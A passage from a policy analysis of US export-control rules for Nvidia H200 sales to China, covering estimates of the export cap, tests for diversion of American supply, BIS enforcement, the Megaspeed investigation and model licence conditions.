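The 85 percent comes from data on where large AI clusters are. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, and all other countries except China had 11.5 percent. CNAS leaves China out of the comparison, which makes sense because the United States did not allow H200 sales there at the time. The more exact US share without China is 86.6 percent, which would give a cap of 866,000.

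IFP uses the same 4.3 million Hoppers and assumes that roughly half were H200s. Its result implies a figure of 2.1 million:

*2,100,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 787,500*

IFP's 75 percent is the American share of the whole world's computing power, including China's, so it is probably too low for a chip that Nvidia could not sell in China. With the 86.6 percent ratio, IFP's sales figure would give a cap of about 909,000. IFP allows for errors of this kind by treating one million as the likely upper limit.

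The highest central estimate comes from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire writes that Nvidia sold around two million H200s "to the United States", which gives a cap of about one million. CNAS uses two million for sales to all countries, so McGuire seems to have counted every H200 sold worldwide as a US sale.

| Estimate | H200s sold | Share counted as American | Cap |
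|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 |
| IFP | About 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500, with an upper limit of about one million |
| McGuire (CFR) | 2 million | 100% | About one million |

These figures cover only the H200. Including AMD's MI325X raises CNAS's cap to the equivalent of 890,000 H200s. McGuire says the rule could allow exports of another million H100s.

The difference between 850,000 and one million is 150,000 chips, nearly 40 percent of the 390,000 H200 equivalents that CNAS expects China's own factories to produce in 2026. The disputed chips are a much smaller share of the world total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts that total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so 150,000 would be less than 1 percent.

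### How reliable are the inputs?

The estimate of 4.3 million Hoppers comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts and reported prices. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang disclosed sales of four million Hoppers outside China by October 2025. The two figures are close, but Epoch's isn't fully independent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that, after correcting an error, the researchers raised their price assumptions because their estimate had come out above Nvidia's figure.

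The split between H100s and H200s is much less certain, because Nvidia has never published it. At an 85 percent American share, the cap would be 637,500 if Nvidia sold 1.5 million H200s and 1,062,500 if it sold 2.5 million. This range is wider than the one from the dispute over offshore chips. Nvidia knows the real number, so a reviewer should ask for it rather than rely on a think tank's estimate.

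Nvidia is less likely to know where all the chips are. The public data on location is consistent but indirect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also puts almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in the United States, as of May 2025. But these shares cover all AI chips, and H200s may be distributed differently. The shares also date from early 2025, but that is less of a problem here because customers had bought most H200s by then.

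A reviewer can find some evidence for the other tests too. Epoch AI lists the country, owner and users of each large cluster in separate columns, which correspond roughly to the three tests. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, so by this estimate at least 71 percent of that computing power would pass the headquarters test. But the figure includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, so a reviewer can't use it as the share for H200s.

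The chip import database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides a newer check on location. It uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone, and was updated on 12 November 2026.

### The cap under each reading

With the 600,000 chips already exported, the application would bring the Chinese total to 880,000. Nvidia would therefore need an American total of at least 1.76 million, or 88 percent of the two million H200s sold.

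On CNAS's inputs, 1.7 million H200s are in the United States and 300,000 are elsewhere. Nobody has published the share of those 300,000 that serves American users, so the shares in this table are assumptions:

| Offshore chips counted as American | American total | Cap | Result for the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (location test) | 1.7 million | 850,000 | Fails by 30,000 |
| One third | 1.8 million | 900,000 | Passes, with 20,000 to spare |
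| All | 2.0 million | 1,000,000 | Passes, with 120,000 to spare |

Nvidia needs only 60,000 of the offshore chips, or one in five, to count as serving US users. A reviewer can use this break-even figure to decide how much work to do. The exact share wouldn't matter if the evidence suggested that Americans used about half of the offshore chips, but the reviewer would need customer records if it suggested a share near a fifth.

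The last two rows assume that every chip in the United States still counts. A strict user test would remove the ones that serve foreigners, such as those a Singaporean company rents in Virginia. Suppose 10 percent of the chips in the United States served foreign users and a third of the offshore chips served Americans:

*1,700,000 × 0.9 + 300,000 × ⅓ = 1,630,000*

The cap would then be 815,000, lower than under the location test. With these inputs, the user test raises the cap only if less than about 6 percent of the chips in the United States serve foreign users. An applicant that adds American users abroad without subtracting foreign users at home is mixing the user test with the location test.

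The headquarters test likewise gives a cap of one million only if American companies own all two million chips. Any H200s that foreign companies own, including those inside the United States, would reduce the total.

### Which Chinese exports count

The number of chips already exported to China matters even more than the number offshore. The example's 600,000 matches the number AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported to be in storage there. But at $27,000 per chip, the reported Chinese price cited by IFP, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would amount to only about 89,000 H200s.

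BIS could instead count all 879,000 chips it had approved by May, an unknown number of them from AMD. The result of the application depends on which figure BIS uses:

| Earlier exports | Number | Total with the new application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one quarter's licensed sales | 89,000 | 369,000 | Passes under every row of the cap table |
| Chips reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 880,000 | Depends on the offshore chips |
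| All approvals by May | 879,000 | 1,159,000 | Fails under every row of the cap table |

The result depends on the offshore question only in the middle case. A reviewer should therefore establish the Chinese total first, using delivery reports under earlier licences. The reviewer should also ask who owns the chips in Hong Kong and how they got there. Nvidia may still own some of them, in which case they would not yet appear in its sales.

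The last row also suggests that the earlier approvals were generous. They would have used almost all of CNAS's combined cap for Nvidia and AMD (equivalent to 890,000 H200s) within months, and they would have exceeded IFP's combined central estimate of 817,000.

### American orders the export may not delay

A broad reading works against Nvidia in the delay clause. Suppose the 30,000 undelivered chips in the example belong to three orders:

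| Order | Chips | Location test | User test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site in Ohio, American users | 10,000 | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Seattle company's site in Dublin, American renters | 15,000 | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Seattle company's site in Dublin, European renters | 5,000 | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Total to hold back | | 10,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |

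If Nvidia sent 280,000 of its 300,000 chips to Shenzhen, it would have 20,000 left. That is enough for the Ohio order, so the export would pass the delay clause under the location test. Nvidia would be 5,000 chips short under the user test and 10,000 short under the headquarters test, so the export would fail the clause under both unless Nvidia could make replacements within normal lead times.

The application therefore fails under every test if the reviewer applies the same test to both conditions. It passes only if Nvidia counts offshore chips toward the cap but ignores offshore orders under the delay clause. The next table shows the largest export each approach would allow. It assumes that a third of existing offshore chips serve Americans, that all chips in the United States count, and that American companies own all two million H200s.

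| Approach | Room under the cap | Stock left after protected orders | Largest export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location test for both | 250,000 | 290,000 | 250,000 |
| User test for both | 300,000 | 275,000 | 275,000 |
| Headquarters test for both | 400,000 | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| User test for the cap, location test for delay | 300,000 | 290,000 | 290,000 |

Because the two conditions share the same wording, the reviewer should hold Nvidia to one reading unless it gives a reason for reading them differently. Difficulty obtaining Dublin's customer records would not be a good reason, because Nvidia would have relied on the same kind of records to increase its cap. The location test is the better-supported reading, and under it the reviewer could recommend a licence for 250,000 chips and refuse the other 30,000.

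The foundry clause is worded differently, which would be a good reason to read it differently, but this matters only if Nvidia has to make more chips.

### Would Americans buy the chips in stock?

IFP also considers an export of existing stock a diversion if even one American customer would buy the chips at the price offered to China.

The public evidence is mixed. Combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests that few customers still wanted to buy them. But customers still wanted to rent them, as the median on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, even though rental prices usually fall as chips age.

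The purchase prices are also hard to interpret. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 for an H200 was below American online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, but industry sources told IFP that some customers could pay as little as $17,000. A large cloud company that could already buy the chips for less than China's price had little reason to want it, while a small laboratory might have welcomed it.

IFP finds only weak public evidence that exporting existing H200s at current prices would take supply from Americans. It recommends that BIS ask for private data on orders and prices.

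IFP's standard is stricter than the regulation. The delay clause covers "existing or new orders", and a laboratory that would buy at a lower price has not placed an order. BIS also did not adopt the GAIN AI Act's requirement that foreign buyers get no better terms than Americans. A reviewer can still use the price comparison to judge whether new orders are likely, but shouldn't reject an application solely because an American buyer might have accepted the Chinese price.

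### IFP's three conditions for diverted production

Now suppose Nvidia has only 200,000 H200s in stock and must make the other 100,000. IFP would find that this production takes capacity from American customers if three conditions are met:

1. The Chinese and American orders compete for at least one manufacturing input.
2. At least one of those shared inputs is in short supply.
3. The inputs used for the Chinese order would otherwise have gone into comparable or better chips for American customers.

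The main inputs are silicon wafers processed at a foundry, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one product.

Some chips compete for identical parts, such as the type of memory stack used in both the H200 and the more powerful B200. Others compete for factory equipment. TSMC's recent manufacturing processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and two of the three large memory makers make the H200's memory with the same process as the newer type in Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Competition for equipment usually affects supply more slowly because factories have to change their production plans first.

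IFP found strong evidence for all three conditions in early 2026. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for one of its most advanced processes was three times capacity. The three main memory makers had sold all their 2026 output. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to Vera Rubin chips for American customers while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. This is the best evidence for the third condition because it shows what Nvidia did with the capacity it didn't use for H200s.

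Industry sources told IFP that the American company Amkor was doing most of the packaging of H200s for China, which probably reduced the pressure on TSMC's packaging lines. But this would not have relieved the shortages of wafers or memory, and a shortage of one shared input is enough to meet the second condition.

CNAS goes further and calls the supply certification "impossible to credibly meet" when important parts of the supply chain are already sold out. That claim is too broad because it doesn't hold for chips already in stock. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in late 2025, before it made more for China, so it could have supplied most of the 879,000 approved chips without new production.

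### How many B200s would 100,000 H200s delay?

IFP calculates the loss from the memory in each chip. An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight:

*100,000 H200s × 6 = 600,000 stacks*

*600,000 stacks ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s*

A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200. For each H200 exported, the lost B200 production is therefore worth more computing power than China gains:

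*0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7*

IFP calls these maximum losses because it assumes that memory makers can't increase supply at all. If they could replace half of the 600,000 stacks, the order would delay only 37,500 B200s. The 1.7 ratio also holds only if Americans would have received every B200.

Suppose 60,000 of the 75,000 B200s were going to sites in the United States, and American companies had ordered the other 15,000 for their sites abroad, to rent 9,000 to Americans and 6,000 to Europeans. The production then takes 60,000 chips from American use under the location test, 69,000 under the user test and 75,000 under the headquarters test. The application fails all three tests because the applicant must certify that it will divert no capacity.

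The reading matters if Nvidia offers to protect American orders and make only other customers wait. It controls how its memory is divided between H200s and B200s, so it could plausibly keep such a promise. It could then make this many H200s for China:

| Test | B200s that Nvidia may delay | H200s it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| User | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Headquarters | 0 | 0 |

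If the user test applies to the foundry clause and the location test applies to the other conditions, Nvidia could export 190,000 chips from stock after setting aside 10,000 for Ohio. It could make another 8,000 for export, bringing the total to 198,000. That is within the cap of 250,000 but well below the 280,000 Nvidia requested.

The calculation assumes that Nvidia uses memory and foundry capacity it has already reserved. If Nvidia bought more, it could take capacity from Google, Amazon, AMD or Microsoft, whose chips use many of the same factories. Only the foundry clause would protect their orders. The reviewer would have to ask TSMC and the memory makers which of these companies would lose capacity.

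### Is supply still short in late 2026?

IFP published its analysis in March, and much of its evidence covers only 2026. A reviewer in December needs newer figures.

Demand is still very strong. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. It expects total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That forecast includes no licensed Hopper sales to China.

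The same figures show that supply can grow over a year, though some of the increase comes from higher prices for newer chips. This weakens the assumption behind IFP's maximum of 75,000 B200s, at least for an order that Nvidia would fill over many months. Suppliers would have much less time to increase supply for an order due within weeks.

Other evidence suggests that shortages will continue into 2027. SK Hynix and Micron together supply almost 80 percent of high-bandwidth memory, and IFP expected their new memory factories to reach mass production in 2027 at the earliest. IFP also cited a forecast that AI would use 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, up from about 60 percent in 2026. Neither forecast proves that a particular input is short today.

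The comparison with the B200 is also becoming outdated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B200's successor, the B300, already made up most of the computing power that Nvidia was selling. Nvidia has since started shipping Vera Rubin systems. A reviewer in December 2026 should ask which chips would get the capacity then. If Vera Rubin chips would get it, the effect will be harder to measure, because they use a newer type of memory and compete with H200s mainly for equipment.

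Prices in China are a poor guide to American supply. AsiaOne reported that sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Beijing's import restrictions can explain much of the increase.

The supply tests also leave out some Chinese orders. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with US export limits. The January conditions apply only to the licensed chips, so Nvidia doesn't have to certify how the RTX cards affect American supply. If the cards use a manufacturing process similar to the H200's, they could take more foundry capacity than the H200 order in the example.

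### Questions for Nvidia and its suppliers

IFP includes a list of questions that BIS could ask. The most useful ones for this application are about facts that the public estimates can't supply:

| Question | Who can answer | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| How do delivery times compare with those of the past 24 months? | Nvidia | Which lead time is normal |
| What prices have American and Chinese customers been offered? | Nvidia | Whether Americans might buy the stock |
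| Who has asked about buying H200s in the past six months? | Nvidia | Whether new American orders are likely |
| What else could the reserved capacity produce, and who has ordered it? | Nvidia, for its own products | Which American orders the export would delay |
| By how much does demand exceed capacity for this process and type of packaging? | TSMC | Whether a shared input is scarce |
| Have you committed all your memory of this type for the next 12 months? | Memory makers | Whether a shared input is scarce |
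| Would more H200 production delay the conversion of factory lines to newer processes? | TSMC | Whether the order would reduce later supply |

With 24 months of delivery times, a reviewer can see whether Nvidia has chosen an unusually slow period as its baseline for "normal lead times".

IFP would let BIS find diversion even if not every answer pointed to it. A reviewer should weigh the evidence as a whole, but one good document can settle a condition. If TSMC confirms that it has idle capacity on the relevant process and the memory makers have unsold stock, the case for diversion is weak even if overall demand for AI chips is strong.

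McGuire doubts that the Commerce Department could ever prove an applicant knew its certification was false. Specific questions would make this easier to prove. Nvidia could defend a general promise about American supply by saying it had made an honest but mistaken forecast. But if it stated that no American customer had an overdue order on the day it applied, BIS could check the statement against Nvidia's order book.

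## Checking the claims after approval

A reviewer approves a licence based on facts that can change before all the servers arrive. Operators move equipment, tenants leave, and American customers cancel orders. BIS has the legal power to track these changes but few staff to do so.

### Conditions, reports and records

BIS can attach conditions to any licence. The licensee, normally the exporter, is responsible for meeting each condition unless BIS directs it at someone else. The licensee must also send the conditions in writing to the parties they bind, but exporters often have little contact with those parties. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, which makes it hard to track how the chips are finally used.

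Under Part 764 of the EAR, statements made to BIS remain in effect after the licence is issued, and whoever made them must tell BIS in writing when a material fact or intention changes. This rule applies without any special condition. If an exporter told BIS that a Californian laboratory would rent a cluster, and then learns that the laboratory has cancelled, the exporter must report the cancellation.

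The exporter can report only the changes it learns about, so it may be tempted not to ask. A letter from senators, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites BIS guidance that deliberately avoiding such information, or "self-blinding", does not protect a company from liability and counts against it in an enforcement case. A reviewer can reduce the temptation by requiring the data centre operator to report changes too.

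Companies must generally keep export records for five years and hand them over when BIS asks. An operator in Malaysia may dispute that this duty covers its customer contracts and usage logs, so the licence should list the records the operator must keep. The licence should also state how long each condition lasts, because BIS usually issues licences for four years and a data centre lease can run for sixteen.

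The reporting duty in the November 2026 rule applies to chips for American-owned sites that use the exclusion. BIS would have to write a similar duty into the licence for a British operator in Johor.

### Site visits and BIS's capacity

BIS calls an inspection after delivery a post-shipment verification. A BIS export control officer posted abroad, or an agent sent from the United States, visits the site to check that the goods are there and that the declared party is using them. The visit requires the host government's cooperation. In China, BIS arranges visits through the Ministry of Commerce. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can restrict a company's access to American goods if the host government prevents a check for 60 days.

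In the mid-2020s, BIS had fewer than 600 employees for all its work and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered most of South-East Asia from Singapore. It completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products. Congress has since raised its budget from $191 million to about $235 million for the 2026 financial year.

Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects. An officer who visited each one once a year would have to inspect more than two a week, in addition to any sites elsewhere in the region.

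Random sampling can make each visit quicker, just as it helps in checking the American total. If 5 percent of the chips at a site are missing, an officer who checks 60 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap:

*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95*

The officer must read the numbers from the chips or servers, not from the operator's spreadsheet.

In February 2026 David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department's BIS, told a House committee that the United States was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) reported that 17 defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that Commerce's monetary penalties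 were eighteen times the level under President Biden. A few large settlements can produce an increase like that, so it doesn't show that BIS inspects more data centres. Nor do the smuggling charges show that it is catching false statements about American supply.

### Penalties for false statements

Anyone who wilfully violates the export control statute can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For 1,000 H200s sold at $27,000 each, the maximum would be $54 million.

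To impose a civil penalty, BIS has to prove that the statement was false or misleading, but it generally doesn't have to prove intent. If a company obtained its licence through such a statement, the licence was void from the start, so each shipment under it may be a further violation.

BIS can also revoke the licence or put a company on the Entity List without proving that anyone lied, but it can't easily get the chips back.

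### How claims go wrong

A site may be too small for the chips ordered for it. Once it is running, its electricity bills test this better than its power contract did before approval. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 busy H200s need a total of about 18 megawatts. If the bills show a steady 6 megawatts, many of the chips are idle, switched off or somewhere else. Leaving chips idle is not wrongdoing, but it undermines a claim that American customers urgently needed them.

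Reviewers should ask more questions about a consignee with no operating history, though AI data centres are a young business and many honest operators are new. Volta, the company renting the Tydal site in Norway, is new, but it has a lease, a technology supplier and a large customer. A new company with large orders and none of these should worry a reviewer. At worst, it could be a front, and CNAS cites the example of the Chinese company Sophgo, which Huawei likely used to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.

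Tenants can also change after approval. At Narvik, Microsoft took capacity that the developers had associated with OpenAI, and the building itself would not have shown this. A change of tenant shows up in records, as a new name on the invoices, a transferred contract, or months of log-ins from a country where the declared customer has no staff. The licence requirement for later changes of use covers a switch to large Chinese customers, but not the loss of an American customer.

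Applicants without contracts may cite letters of intent, market forecasts or an announcement naming a famous laboratory as evidence of American demand. These show interest, but the laboratory can still withdraw without paying anything. A contract that it can cancel at any time without a fee is not much better. The reviewer should look for a contract that sets a price, a quantity, a start date and a cancellation fee.

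Long resale chains make these claims harder to check. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had come from the United States and gone on to Malaysia. Officials did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). The investigation began with an anonymous tip rather than a routine check.

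### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. According to a joint statement by the Departments of Justice and Commerce, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

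On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any diversion had been proved or identify any chips that reached unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

Singapore's police and customs have separately been investigating suspected false declarations in server purchases since February 2025, and whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another country, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by Huang, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They warned her and barred her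 from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that the investigation of the company was continuing, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Nvidia has previously said that it found no evidence of diversion.

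The allegations come mostly from journalists and politicians:

| Disputed point | Allegation or report | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Bloomberg reported that imports did not appear to match the chips in known data centres | BIS inspected in June 2025 but has not published what it found |
| Size of the business | The New York Times found two employees at the Singapore office on a weekday | A small office doesn't show how many people work at the data centres |
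| Links to China | Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese state-owned cloud company | BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies |
| Amount purchased | Reports range from more than $4.8 billion over two years to $12 billion of deals | Neither government has confirmed a figure |

Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports the Bloomberg finding, and The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes the office visit. Senator Cotton made his claim in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, which his office published in 2025. The mismatch in chip numbers is the most serious of these points because an inventory could confirm or refute it. But outsiders may not know about every site, so a gap in public data does not prove that chips are missing.

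Much of the argument confuses the accusation that chips were smuggled into China with the accusation that Chinese companies rented them abroad. Proof that Chinese customers logged in from Shanghai would not show that a chip had left Malaysia. If a chip were missing, that alone wouldn't show who had it. When Megaspeed was buying chips, BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was not an export. The New York Times describes Chinese-built data centres in South-East Asia as operating in "a legal gray area".

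The case also shows that enforcement can be slow, since seventeen months passed between the inspection and the Entity List decision. Before the November 2026 rule, exports of these chips to Singapore or Malaysia usually needed no licence unless the buyer had a Chinese parent, so there were often no licence conditions to enforce. Megaspeed is now paying lawyers to compile an inventory that BIS could have required from the first delivery.

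### Can BIS prove a certification false?

CNAS calls the safeguards in the January 2026 rule "almost entirely unenforceable", mostly because of what happens inside China. A buyer can pass chips to another company, a prohibited user can rent them through the cloud, and Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. BIS would rely on a company like Alibaba to report its own customers against the Communist Party's wishes.

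McGuire's doubt about proving that a certification was knowingly false applies more broadly, to every certification in the rule. He also thinks that applying the rule faithfully would block most exports to China, while applying it loosely would leave the security concerns unaddressed. The approvals up to May 2026 suggest that BIS has leaned towards applying it loosely.

Prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Supermicro diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China. In their letter, the senators ask how Nvidia could monitor customers in China itself if it couldn't detect the alleged diversion. The same two senators, Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, asked Commerce to investigate whether Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's public remarks about smuggling had misled the officials who granted the company's licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s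 smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

In the January rule, BIS commits to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what applicants certify. Some claims are easier to confirm than others. BIS can check a count of American shipments against delivery records, and a claim that no American order is late against the order book. A claim about what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order is much harder to check, because both sides can produce a plausible forecast. BIS can also confirm little about remote users in Shanghai without Beijing's help.

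McGuire's argument is strongest for criminal cases, where prosecutors have to show what the applicant knew. To impose a civil penalty or treat a licence as void, BIS only has to show that the statement was false or misleading. So the argument holds for the foundry clause and for conduct inside China, but is overstated for the unit count and overdue orders.

CNAS proposes that exporters bear "a significant burden of proof" that sales to China take no capacity from Americans. This would help more than any penalty, because a reviewer could refuse an application for lack of data without having to prove that the exporter lied. CNAS also wants location verification, which can reveal that a chip is missing but not whether the reported cloud customer is the one using it.

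Outside researchers can add to BIS's checks. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, combined Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. BIS can use work like this to decide which sites to visit first, though trade data seldom identifies individual chips.

All of these remedies depend on officials being willing to use them. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy rather than a hard limit, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the cap. A reviewer can't change that, but can write conditions clear enough that a breach would be hard to ignore.

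### Model condition on location

Suppose a British operator applies for 10,000 H200s for a site in Johor, and argues that the chips will mainly serve Americans. A Californian laboratory plans to reserve 7,000 of them. If the reviewer recommends approval because of the laboratory, the licence should say so and should protect that reason with conditions. One would keep the chips in place:

> The operator will install every chip at the named site within 30 days of delivery and send BIS a list of serial numbers each quarter. It will not move a chip without BIS's written permission, except to return a faulty chip to the manufacturer. It will admit BIS, or an auditor BIS accepts, on two business days' notice.

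If the operator can't produce the chip that matches a serial number, that would show a breach, unless repair records explain it. A warranty claim filed from another country for one of the chips would also show a breach, as would a shipping record for servers leaving the site. Low electricity use would only justify a visit.

### Model condition on users

The chips could stay in Johor while the laboratory leaves, so a separate condition should cover the tenants:

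> The operator will keep at least 7,000 chips reserved for customers whose staff direct the work from the United States. A chip does not count if the customer has committed it to users elsewhere or if the operator resells its idle time to such users. The operator will report reserved chips and chip-hours by customer each quarter. It will tell BIS within five business days if a reservation ends or passes to someone else, and will have 90 days to find a replacement.

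The 90 days allow for ordinary business changes. After that, clear evidence of a breach would include a contract amendment that cuts the reservation to 4,000 chips, a sublease to a company in Singapore, or invoices showing that the operator sells the laboratory's idle hours to Europeans. An operator that knew of the change and didn't report it would have broken the reporting duty even if it found a new American customer in time. Log-ins from abroad are weaker evidence, because they may come from American engineers who are travelling.

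The operator will need the laboratory's consent to share these records, because a contract like the one at Tydal can forbid even naming the customer. A reviewer should require that consent before approval, or the report BIS receives will lack the important information.

An American competitor in Johor that uses the exclusion would not face this condition, and a reviewer can't correct that difference through a single licence. But the British operator's case for approval rests on who its customers are, so it's fair to ask for proof that it still has them.

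### Model condition on deliveries

BIS has the most influence over chips that haven't shipped yet, so the licence should release them in stages:

> The exporter will ship the chips in four batches of 2,500. Before each batch ships, BIS must receive signed contracts under which American customers reserve at least 1,750 of those chips, and written confirmation from each customer. Shipments will stop while the operator is breaching any other condition.

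The 1,750 figure keeps each batch of 2,500 chips at the promised 70 percent. If the laboratory withdraws after the first delivery, only 2,500 chips, rather than all 10,000, will be in Johor without their American customer.

Dates would reveal most breaches. For example, a batch that left the factory on 3 March under a contract signed on 20 March shipped too early. If a customer told BIS it never agreed to the quantity in the contract, that would raise the more serious problem of a false statement. BIS should then hold the remaining chips while it investigates. Strong American demand for computing in general would not excuse the exporter, because the condition requires particular customers to have signed for particular chips.
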